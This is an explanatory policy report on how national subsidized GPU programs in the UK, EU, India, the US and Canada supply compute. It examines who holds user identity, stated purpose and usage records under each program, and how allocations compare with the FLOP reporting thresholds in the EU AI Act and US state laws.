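# National subsidized GPU programs and the reach of compute-based AI governance

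## Why regulators look at computing power

National subsidized GPU programs give eligible users free or below-market access to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips behind artificial intelligence (AI). GPUs suit AI well because they carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Compute-based AI governance means regulating AI through the supply and use of this computing power, or compute. Regulators who take this approach ask who can get large amounts of compute, how much of it went into a particular model, and what people do with it. Governments run the subsidy programs to widen access to compute, while regulators mostly want to monitor that access and occasionally deny it. Whether subsidized supply helps or hinders regulators depends on how each program works and what they need to find out.

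### Training, fine-tuning and running a model

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the software that uses them. To train a model, a developer passes enormous quantities of text, images or other data through it, adjusting the weights a little each time until the outputs become useful. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, chosen set of data, for instance to teach a general language model to read medical notes. Running a model, called inference, computes an answer to a user's question without changing the weights.

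Training, fine-tuning and running a model need very different amounts of compute. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but a cluster of only a few GPUs can run it afterwards, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning typically needs less than 1% of the compute of the original training. Each answer from a model takes little compute, but popular services answer so many people that *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimated that most AI compute already went to running models.

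The size of a training run is its total FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations (such as additions and multiplications) it performs on numbers with decimals. Programs that hand out access to GPUs instead count GPU-hours, each of which is one GPU in use for one hour. The H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, can do at most about 10¹⁵ (one quadrillion) FLOP a second in ordinary training, half the headline figure NVIDIA lists for work in which the chip can skip zeros. That would give 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, but real runs fall short because chips sit idle until data arrives or other chips finish their work. A worked example in the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, equates 370,000 H100 GPU-hours with 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ per GPU-hour.

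At that rate, a university team using 64 H100s for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²² FLOP in 10,752 GPU-hours. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 model took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The team would need about 280 million GPU-hours to match that.

### What makes compute a handle

Developers need data, algorithms, skilled people and compute, but only compute is a physical thing that others can't use while one user has it. Sastry and colleagues, from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, built the standard argument for governing AI through compute on this fact. They point to four properties.

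Compute is detectable because large clusters need land, permits and a grid connection. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can cut off a user's access to it. Access to ideas can't be cut off in the same way. The US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s, and attempts to restrict a published training method or a model whose weights are already online would likely fail too.

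Computing power can also be measured. Chips have known speeds, so an outsider can estimate what a cluster is capable of, and a developer can estimate the FLOP of a training run before it starts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, counts this among the key advantages of using training compute as a yardstick. FLOP totals can be estimated before there is a model to test. They also track cost, which helps identify the best-funded developers, and a third party can potentially check them without seeing trade secrets.

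Finally, few firms make the chips. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced production. Nvidia designs the chips behind more than 66% of the AI computing capacity in use, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

Compute matters to regulators because it has strongly affected what models can do. Performance improves fairly predictably as developers add compute, data and model size, so developers have kept adding compute. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

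Governments regulate the harmful uses of most products, and Sastry and colleagues expect them to do the same with AI, but they think this is too weak on its own against the gravest risks. Copies of a model can be stolen and run on modest hardware, and a single copy can do wide damage if it helps someone design a pathogen. Barnett, who wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development, goes further, arguing that no state could convince a rival that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model. Regulators can detect training more easily because it takes much more hardware.

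Satellite images can locate a data center, but only the company operating the machines inside can tell whether they are training a language model or simulating the weather. Regulators therefore have to turn to that company for this information.

### Capability per FLOP keeps rising

The main weakness of the approach is that the same capability takes less compute every year, because developers find better algorithms and, perhaps more important, better training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a tenfold drop a year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. Epoch AI's older *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated a halving every eight months, or a little under threefold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works, gives a figure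 of about sixtyfold. That figure is based on the models that reach an existing level of capability with the least compute so far, so it measures the pace that matters for a user with a small budget.

Researchers have to infer these rates from a handful of models, often without knowing the true training compute, so no single estimate is reliable, but the compute needed to reach a given capability is clearly falling. If it falls tenfold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁴ in two years. Epoch AI also finds that a dollar buys 49% more AI chip performance each year. Combined with the tenfold fall in compute, this would cut the cost of reaching a fixed capability about fifteenfold a year. At the cautious end of the range, the cost still falls by two thirds a year.

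However, in experiments that Epoch AI describes, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. If gains grow with scale like this, users with small allocations benefit less than the headline rates suggest. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, far less compute than any serious language model uses, so applying the trend to those models requires a long extrapolation.

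Erben and colleagues, who defend FLOP thresholds, advise governments to use them only to identify the ten or twenty most advanced models, and to revise the threshold regularly. This helps a regulator see who is ahead, but it doesn't address a fixed danger, such as a model that can coach a novice through making a weapon, because the computing power needed to train such a model falls further below the threshold every year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

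Compute thresholds have other gaps. Models now gain ability by running longer on each question, but *Beyond Training* (2026) found that existing threshold rules count training compute and attach no duty to running a model. Narrow models, such as some in biology, can be dangerous with little compute. Sastry and colleagues accept this but still recommend leaving small-scale compute alone, because monitoring everyone would intrude too much on privacy and give too much power to those doing the monitoring. On that view, compute is useful for identifying the largest developers but is a poor measure of danger among smaller projects, including most university ones.

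### Three tasks for a regulator

Rules that work through compute ask somebody to do one of three jobs.

Threshold reporting is a legal duty, normally the developer's, to tell an authority about a model or training run above a stated FLOP total. The EU's AI Act sets one such threshold. The authority needs a FLOP figure it can trust and the name of whoever is responsible.

Before granting access, a compute supplier screens customers by checking who they are, whom they act for and what they intend to do. Banks call the same checks know-your-customer (KYC), and AI policymakers have borrowed the term.

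Misuse monitoring means observing how people use the machines once they have access, to find breaches of the law or of the terms of access. It is the most intrusive job because the evidence may be in a user's code and data.

### What a compute provider can do

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of how suppliers could carry out these jobs. It assigns four roles to compute providers, meaning any firms that make computing resources available for AI, and assesses how far existing technology supports each role.

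| Role | What the provider does | Feasibility in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects buildings, networks and customers' models from theft | Good against opportunists, weak against well-funded experts |
| Record keeper | Keeps records of customers and their usage | High; providers already do it for billing |
| Verifier | Checks who customers are, what type of job they run and how much compute it takes | Likely for large jobs; details of code and data stay hidden |
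| Enforcer | Limits or ends access | High for a customer's account; not yet possible for one particular model |

To verify a developer's claims, a provider has to do more than keep records. Suppose a developer must report any training run above some threshold, and tells its provider that it is training several small models instead of one large one. The provider compares that statement with the usage it has measured and flags a mismatch for investigation. It can probably tell large-scale training from large-scale use of a finished model, and estimate the FLOP, from metering and basic technical data alone. It cannot tell what data went into the model without looking at the customer's files.

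Heim and colleagues call their scheme a conceptual model, and it has limits that matter for public programs. They designed it for companies that serve the biggest AI developers, and it would spare smaller customers most of the checks. They also warn that, unless all providers report in the same way, a developer could split its work among several so that none of them sees the whole.

### When the provider is the state

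A national GPU program brings the government into this chain as a supplier. States have long bought supercomputers for weather forecasting and climate research, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (2024) treats both those machines and the newer AI schemes as uses of public funds to give particular groups access to compute. Current examples include IndiaAI, the EU's EuroHPC and the US National AI Research Resource. According to *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025), governments fund these programs because universities produce knowledge that benefits everyone, earn little from it, and cannot afford the chips that research increasingly needs. Typically, a program body sets the rules and chooses among applicants. An operator, which may be a university, a supercomputing center or a cloud company, runs the machines. Each successful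 project receives an allocation, which is a fixed amount of GPU-hours.

On paper, subsidized GPU programs look ideal for regulators. A program must ask applicants for their names, institutions and purposes to choose among them, and its operator must meter GPU-hours to ration them. The state therefore already has much of the information that threshold reporting and customer screening are meant to produce, and it can reject an application or end an allocation under the program's own terms. Heim and colleagues mention the US program as one whose usage records could inform policy.

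The opposite expectation starts from the programs' purpose, which is to provide GPUs to people who could not otherwise pay for them. Officials whom ministers judge on take-up have reason to keep forms short and machines in use, and every extra check delays a project. Many programs also depend on private firms for delivery, and the Ada Lovelace Institute warns that such hybrids risk giving up public control. Barnett lists the spread of AI chips beyond a few large sites as one way governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and adds that governments may contribute by stockpiling compute themselves.

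Barnett, however, worries about chips that nobody tracks. A GPU in a public supercomputing center stays in one place while researchers use it remotely, and its owner knows where it is. The worry applies more where public money buys hardware that recipients keep, or pays for time with many separate cloud companies. A program could also keep excellent records of allocations too small for any reporting rule to cover.

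## Four ways governments supply subsidized GPUs

Governments supply subsidized GPUs in four main ways. The UK and the EU pay for supercomputers and place them in public computing centers. India runs a website through which users book machines from private clouds at a reduced price. The US pools machines that companies and public institutions contribute, and Canada refunds part of a company's ordinary cloud bill. A regulator would want to know who a user is, what they said they would do with the GPUs and what they ran, and different organizations hold that information under each design.

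To compare them, suppose a small company wants to fine-tune an openly available language model to summarize hospital notes. It needs 4,000 GPU-hours, which is eight GPUs running for three weeks.

### Public machines in public centers

The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) began with two government-funded supercomputers. Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. Dawn, at the University of Cambridge, launched with just over 1,000 Intel GPUs. The universities run the machines but don't choose most of the projects that use them. Applications go to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British research, which assesses them with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

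A newcomer would normally apply through the Gateway route, which UKRI designed for first-time users and for testing code before a larger request. The company fills in an online form about the project, the GPU time it wants and its team. It also uploads a compliance and cost statement and its answers to the assessment questions, and UKRI shares the whole application with DSIT. One member of a joint delivery team then checks that the project is in scope, that access would add something, and that the compliance information raises no concerns.

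UKRI aims to do this monthly and to give successful applicants access within two months of submission. The company receives an offer letter, then a link to the program's portal, and accepts the terms by logging in. It pays nothing for the GPUs, but subsidy law requires it to put its own money into the project. The donated compute can make up at most 70% of a small firm's eligible costs in a feasibility study or industrial research, and at most 45% in later-stage development. UKRI therefore learns the company's project budget as well as its plans, while academic groups don't have to supply budget figures.

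The job runs in Bristol or Cambridge. As on any shared supercomputer, scheduling software queues jobs and logs how many GPUs each one used and for how long. The university has this log, while UKRI and DSIT have the application.

The EU does something similar through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), which buys supercomputers with EU money and matching national money. Each of its AI Factories combines a supercomputer suited to AI with staff who help users, and a national or university computing center hosts it. By June 2026 there were 19 factories in 16 countries, plus 13 smaller "antennas", for an investment of €2.6 billion, according to EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026).

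EuroHPC JU allocates only the EU's share of time on these machines, and the host countries allocate the rest under their own rules. Even EuroHPC JU's complete files would therefore omit some projects on a given machine.

Companies can choose among three access modes. The hospital-notes company would probably start with the smallest, described in EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025). It submits a brief application, and staff check that it is eligible and that the job is technically sound. They process applications first come, first served, and can grant access within two working days. The company can then use a single system for one, two or three months.

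Access is free. In return, users of the AI Factories agree to submit a report when their allocation ends, acknowledge the program in their publications and take part in events that publicize the results. Companies describe their own work to EuroHPC JU in the final report, and the host center logs how much compute they used.

### A government portal over private clouds

Under IndiaAI, the Indian government's national AI program, cloud companies that have won a place on an approved list provide GPUs from their own data centers. IndiaAI runs the portal where users apply, and it pays part of the price.

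In February 2026 the program had more than 38,000 GPUs available at 65 rupees an hour, well under one US dollar and nearly a third of the average world price. It also had 1,050 TPUs, which are Google's AI chips. These figures come from *Democratising AI in India* (2026), a paper by the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office. The chip totals cover what providers have made available, and far fewer chips may be in use at a given moment. The portal listed 197 end users in mid-2026, which is small for 38,000 GPUs, though one end user can be a whole company or university.

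The hospital-notes company would log in through one of the government's digital identity services and upload documents to prove that it qualifies as a startup or small business. After a designated official verified the documents, the company would submit a project proposal with its technical approach, expected impact and a draft bill based on the portal's price list.

The company gets automatic approval because it requested fewer than 5,000 GPU-hours. A committee, the PMEC, decides on larger requests. Users must submit these between the 1st and the 25th of the month, and the committee publishes the approved list around the 10th of the next month. An approval lapses if the user doesn't start within 30 days.

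From then on the company deals mostly with its cloud provider, which opens the account, runs the machines and sends the bill. At 65 rupees an hour, 4,000 GPU-hours cost 260,000 rupees, or somewhat less than US$3,000. IndiaAI has the company's verified identity and proposal, while the provider knows what compute the company used. IndiaAI presumably also sees billing totals, since it has to calculate the subsidy, but these are much less detailed than the provider's technical logs.

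Startups that want to build large models from scratch go through a separate competition. IndiaAI received more than 500 proposals and chose 12 startups in the first two phases, so officials have examined the biggest projects much more closely than those that come through the portal.

### A pool of contributed machines

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) started as a pilot in January 2024 under the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic research. Federal agencies and universities offered time on existing supercomputers, and companies including Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia contributed cloud credits or access to their systems. The pilot did not buy a large machine itself. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reported that the pilot connected about 900 research teams and educators with AI resources in its first two and a half years.

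The program serves research and education, so the hospital-notes company would struggle to get in. A university lab with the same project would have a much better chance. In the pilot, a lab requested specific resources through a shared website, and reviewers judged the request. If they accepted it, the organization providing the resource set up the lab's access under its own terms. The lab might get a login at a supercomputing center in Texas or credit on a commercial cloud account.

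When a lab prepares its data on one contributor's machines and trains on another's, each contributor holds only part of the usage record. Nobody at the center of the program automatically has the full record, although reviewers have the original proposal.

NAIRR's usage records were scattered during the pilot, but that may change. In September 2026 NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run a NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The grant pays for coordination, user support and software, while contributors continue to supply the machines. The two centers will build a single national portal for finding resources, getting access and managing research workflows. If researchers launch jobs through the portal as well as applying there, the Operations Center could hold much of the usage record. If the portal only sends researchers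 on to the contributors, the records will stay scattered.

### Refunds on commercial cloud bills

Under Canada's AI Compute Access Fund, a company buys compute from a cloud provider, pays the bill and claims part of it back from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal department that runs the fund. The fund uses no government machines or government booking system.

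The fund opened with C$300 million, and in November 2026 the government added C$700 million, bringing the total to C$1 billion. *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the fund now refunds up to 80% of the cost of compute from a Canadian-owned provider and up to 50% from any other. On a bill of C$1 million, a company could pay as little as C$200,000 with a Canadian-owned cloud, or C$500,000 with an American one.

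Under ISED's *Program Guide* for the first phase, the higher rate was two thirds and applied to any provider incorporated in Canada with its data centers there, so a multinational's Canadian subsidiary could qualify. The new top rate depends on ownership, so an American cloud company with a data center in Montreal presumably now falls into the 50% group.

Projects must have compute costs between C$100,000 and C$5 million. At about C$3 per GPU-hour, a plausible market price, that range buys roughly 33,000 to 1.7 million GPU-hours. The hospital-notes project would cost around C$12,000 at that price, well below the minimum. The fund suits the same company a few years later, when it has revenue or a Series A investment (usually a startup's first large round of venture capital), fewer than 500 employees, and a plan to run its model for paying clinics.

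The first call under Canada's enlarged fund is for health and life sciences projects, and applications close on 4 January 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Canadian govt boosts investment in AI Compute Access Fund*.

Under the first-phase procedure, the company opens a government business account, verifies its identity and sends a short statement of interest. ISED answers within about five business days. If it accepts, the company files a full application, in which it discloses far more about itself than small users of the other programs do. According to ISED's *Application Guide*, the company submits the names and affiliations of its board members, two years of financial statements, a commercialization plan, a project budget and a copy of its contract with the cloud provider. It also gives information on the data centers it will use and agrees to a credit check.

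ISED aims to decide within 60 to 90 business days of the closing date. The first call closed on 31 July 2025, but the Government of Canada (2026) did not announce the first 44 projects, worth C$66 million, until 12 May 2026. Another 45 companies, with C$52 million, were not announced until 26 November, though some may have heard privately before then. The 89 companies have been promised about C$1.3 million each on average.

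Successful applicants sign a contribution agreement with ISED. The cloud provider isn't a party to it. The company submits claims up to four times a year, and ISED pays each one after a program officer verifies it. The company also sends ISED an annual report on spending and technical progress, and a final summary when the project ends.

Unlike programs built around research projects, the fund covers inference as well as training and fine-tuning. Canada can therefore end up paying for the compute that runs a commercial product while customers use it. ISED knows the company but has no record of those customers.

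### Where the records end up

| Program | Who owns the chips | Who approves access | Who knows the user's identity | Who has the stated purpose | Who has the usage records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AIRR | Public money paid for them; the universities of Bristol and Cambridge run them | UKRI and DSIT | UKRI, DSIT and the host university | UKRI and DSIT | Host university |
| EuroHPC AI Factories | EuroHPC JU, in some cases jointly with the host | EuroHPC JU, for the EU's share of time | EuroHPC JU and the host center | EuroHPC JU | Host center |
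| IndiaAI | Approved cloud companies | Automatic under 5,000 GPU-hours; a committee above that | IndiaAI and the cloud company | IndiaAI | Cloud company |
| US NAIRR | Companies, universities and federal agencies | Reviewers, in the pilot | The program and each contributor | The program | Each contributor, for its own machines |
| Canada's fund | Commercial cloud companies | ISED | ISED and the cloud company | ISED | Cloud company; ISED receives claims and reports |

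In all five programs, one organization has a record of what the user promised to do, and another has a record of how much compute they used. Checking one against the other means combining the records, which is harder in some designs than in others.

Getting records on users should be easiest in the UK, where a government department would be asking a publicly funded university about a machine the government paid for. In the EU, the request goes from EuroHPC JU in Luxembourg to a host center in another country. The center works for EuroHPC JU on this machine, so the request is normal, but the center has no reason to hand over records on users whom its own government chose.

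IndiaAI has to ask a private company for information about one of the company's customers. It has some leverage because the company wants its subsidy and needs to stay on the approved list. The US program would have to ask every contributor that served the project. Some contributors donate their compute, which gives them less reason to accept new reporting duties.

Canada's arrangement is the most indirect because ISED learns about the machines mainly from the company's paperwork. Its records are also in dollars, and a dollar total alone isn't enough to work out a FLOP figure. A claim for C$1 million means about 333,000 GPU-hours at C$3 each but only 200,000 at C$5. ISED could ask for a detailed invoice listing machine types and hours, but it would still see only part of the company's compute, since applicants don't have to put their whole cloud bill into the project. A company could train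 a large model with its own money on the same account, and only the cloud provider would know.

ISED knows each recipient's board members, finances and commercial plan, and has a signed agreement that lets it refuse to pay. IndiaAI's portal and EuroHPC JU's Playground form collect much less about small users. Canada therefore knows a lot about who its users are but relatively little about their computing, while the reverse is true of British and European host centers.

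### Fast approval for small requests

Most of these programs have a faster application process for small users. Reviewing every request in depth would take more staff time than a small allocation justifies, and a startup that waits half a year for eight GPUs will probably give up or pay for a commercial cloud.

IndiaAI's limit of 5,000 GPU-hours is enough to run eight GPUs for 26 days, and no committee reviews the project before the user starts. The user's proposal gives IndiaAI a record of the project's purpose, but the main check at this size is the official's earlier review of the user's documents. Once verified, a user could presumably make another small request.

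The UK's Gateway gives a project up to 10,000 GPU-hours to use within three months, enough to keep four or five GPUs running around the clock. UKRI calls the review "light touch", but a person reads each application, and at up to two months it's the slowest of the quick tracks. UKRI doesn't limit the number of applications from one organization. This makes sense for a university with hundreds of research groups, but it means the 10,000 GPU-hour cap applies to each project, not the whole institution.

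EuroHPC JU has two quick routes for smaller requests, and it assesses applications to both as they arrive, with no closing dates. Playground is for small tests. Fast Lane offers experienced supercomputer users up to 50,000 GPU-hours, enough to run 64 GPUs for about a month. Larger requests go to the Large Scale mode, where evaluators review applications in batches after two cut-off dates a month.

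Canada has no equivalent, because its C$100,000 minimum excludes projects of this size, and it accepts only one application per business number in each call.

These limits are hard to compare exactly because the amount of computing done in an hour differs between Dawn's Intel GPUs, new Nvidia chips and older chips in Indian data centers. But the ceilings in India and the EU differ by a factor of ten, which suggests that officials set them based on their own staffing and capacity rather than on a shared view of how much compute is risky.

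### Europe's planned Gigafactories

The EU's next step is much bigger and combines the designs. EuroHPC JU wants up to seven AI Gigafactories. When complete, each would have at least 75,000 H100 equivalents, meaning chips with the combined computing power of 75,000 Nvidia H100s. Each site would have at least three to four times as many advanced AI processors as the EU's most powerful AI Factory today. Industry would build, own and run the sites, and public bodies would be large early customers.

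EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) opened the bidding on 30 July 2026 with a deadline of 12 November. A week before that deadline, EuroHPC JU updated its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) and replaced the single deadline with one for each size of site. Bids for large sites were due on 3 December 2026. Bids for medium sites are due on 4 February 2027, to give governments time to finish their national budgets and commit the money. Bidders who had already started or submitted a tender had to enter it again for technical reasons.

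| | Medium sites (Lot 1) | Large sites (Lot 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Planned number | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum size at first, in H100 equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum size after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per site, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per site, expansion (expected) | €400 million | €800 million |
| Bids due | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

The site sizes and funding amounts come from EuroHPC JU's June briefing for industry, which it labeled preliminary. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* gives the same funding figures for the large sites, taken from the published call. National governments are to match the EU's contribution. If all seven sites go ahead, together they would start with at least 220,000 H100 equivalents and grow to at least 600,000.

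Much of the headline €30 billion is uncertain. The EU's first-phase contributions add up to €1 billion, roughly the amount Stan (2026) counts as committed in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*. The EU's other €4 billion would have to come from its next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. Matching national money would bring the public total to €10 billion, and EuroHPC JU hopes for more than €20 billion from private investors.

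Agence Europe lists 18 member states that have signed the joint purchasing agreement, including Germany, France, Spain, Italy and Poland. Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton have teamed up to bid for a site in the Nordic and Baltic region (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). EuroHPC JU planned to choose winners in early 2027 and expects sites to start work within 18 months of selection. The later deadline will probably delay the medium sites by a couple of months.

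For a user, a Gigafactory would work partly like an AI Factory and partly like a commercial cloud. The EU and participating governments would buy some of the computing time from the consortium, which would sell the rest on the open market. The EU and governments could allocate their time or resell it to users they choose. According to EuroHPC JU's answers to governments' questions before the call, each government decides how to manage and allocate its own share. The hospital-notes company might get its GPU-hours from EuroHPC JU, from its own government or directly from the consortium, and a different organization would hold its application in each case.

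The consortium would see how much compute most users consume, regardless of who granted them access. It would also have to screen users, because EuroHPC JU wants to limit access to those from approved countries. But under the June briefing, a consortium can bring in an "anchor customer", such as a large international cloud company, which can keep operational control of the capacity it takes. That company would serve its own customers on the site and keep their accounts and logs in its own systems. Its users would still face security scrutiny, but a publicly backed Gigafactory could contain a block of GPUs whose day-to-day records neither EuroHPC JU nor the consortium holds.

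## Threshold reporting and the size of an allocation

Almost every subsidized allocation provides far too little compute, measured in FLOP, to trigger a legal reporting duty on its own. A few are large enough, and small ones can together reach a reporting threshold.

### The thresholds and their status

The EU AI Act has the most direct reporting duty. It presumes that a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer (the "provider" in the Act) must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or of learning that it will.

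The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain most of the detail. Developers reserve compute long before they train, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main run begins and to notify it then if the estimate exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer with a lower estimate has to keep tracking its usage, because later work on the same model counts toward the total. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and describes the method, and the Commission accepts an error of up to 30%. A developer can argue that its model is too weak to pose systemic risk, but it has to supply the evidence. Its duties, which include evaluating the model, reporting serious incidents and keeping the model secure, continue while the Commission decides.

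The guidelines also use a lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, as a sign that a model is general-purpose if it generates language or turns text into images or video. A developer whose model falls between the two figures does not have to notify the Commission, but must keep technical documentation that the Commission can ask for, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The lower figure is only an indicator, so a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech falls outside the rules. Epoch AI had already counted at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP in 2025, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

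These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict market access and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to this year's amendments to the Act, lists eleven changes, none of which changes the 10²⁵ figure.

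That threshold may change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it despite requests from experts and governments. An internal note from earlier in the year listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Raising the threshold would leave the typical subsidized project even further below the level that triggers reporting.

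Two US states have thresholds ten times higher. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that any company that has started such a run counts as a frontier developer, and that those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents. They don't have to notify the state of each training run.

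New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed a rewritten version in March 2026 that closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). An earlier version identified the largest developers by their spending on compute, but lawmakers replaced that test with California's $500 million revenue threshold, as the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains. Both state laws face some federal pressure because President Trump signed an order in December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

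In the US, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, or above 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. It also covered computing clusters of about 100,000 H100s or more. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Of these thresholds, only the biological one both targeted a specific danger and was low enough for an academic project to plausibly reach. The current EU, California and New York rules don't set a separate, lower threshold for biological models.

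| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Status in December 2026 | What the developer must do | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Enforceable since August 2026 | Notify the Commission | Within two weeks, usually before training |
| EU guidelines, general-purpose model | 10²³ | Non-binding indicator, in use | Keep documents, publish a data summary | From release |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force | Publish safety information, report incidents | Around release and after incidents |
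| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Starts 1 January 2027 | Broadly as in California | Broadly as in California |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biology | Revoked January 2025 | Report to the Commerce Department | Ongoing, including planned runs |

### When research is exempt

Many users of national GPU programs are researchers, and the EU AI Act gives them an exemption. According to *Recital 25*, the Act excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a model reaches the market. A university that trains a model and only studies it has nothing to report, however many FLOP the training uses.

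The position is less clear when the university publishes the model. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers who post models alongside their papers on sites such as Hugging Face may fall under the Act. The Commission lists uploading a model to a public repository as an example of placing it on the market. However, the Act's definition refers to supply "in the course of a commercial activity", and a university could argue that sharing weights with other researchers isn't commercial. Companies have less room for argument. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, points out that the Act may cover even models that a company never releases, and the Commission includes models used internally when they are essential to a service the company sells.

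The Commission originally proposed 10²² FLOP for its lower threshold, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). It raised the figure to 10²³ after noticing that the models below 10²³ in its sample came from academic groups and research nonprofits that had trained them only for research. A single award from the UK's Gateway route would have provided enough compute to reach the original threshold.

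California's threshold depends on compute rather than purpose, whereas the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 exempted accredited universities doing academic research. The difference hardly matters at 10²⁶ FLOP, because a university would need about 69 million GPU-hours to reach the threshold. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the California legislature's finding that smaller developers might pose catastrophic risks in the future and might then need further legislation. The same bill set up a group to design CalCompute, a public cloud for AI research, according to an analysis for the California Legislature (2025). CalCompute's users would almost certainly fall far below the bill's threshold.

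A program body can't settle a project's legal status by classing the project as research. In the EU, that status can change on the day the team releases its model, which may be long after the allocation ends.

### Converting GPU-hours into FLOP

The Commission's guidelines give a formula for estimating training compute from hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of GPUs, L is how long they run, in seconds, H is the peak speed of one GPU in FLOP per second, and U is the share of that peak the job achieves. An H100 has a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If a job achieves 40% of it, one GPU-hour gives 3,600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4, or 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

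The Commission's H100 example assumes 50% utilization, which gives the figure of 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per GPU-hour. Large training runs often achieve slightly less. Meta reported 38% to 43% for the largest Llama 3 model. The calculations below use 40%, and the difference from 50% is within the 30% error that the Commission accepts.

| Allocation | GPU-hours | FLOP | Share of 10²³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI automatic approval | 5,000 | 7.2 × 10²¹ | 7% |
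| UK Gateway award | 10,000 | 1.4 × 10²² | 14% |
| EuroHPC Fast Lane award | 50,000 | 7.2 × 10²² | 72% |

A project needs about 69,000 GPU-hours to reach 10²³ FLOP and about 6.9 million to reach 10²⁵. No single allocation from these quick tracks provides even the lower figure, but a team with a full Fast Lane award could pass 10²³ if it achieved more than 56% of peak on the H100, or 40% on NVIDIA's newer B200, which is more than twice as fast. A limit in GPU-hours allows more FLOP with each generation of chips, unless the program body lowers it.

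Numerical precision has a similar effect. The H100's peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second is for 16-bit numbers, which are common in training. With 8-bit numbers it can do about twice as many, and the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. An operator therefore needs to know both the chip and the number format to convert hours into FLOP.

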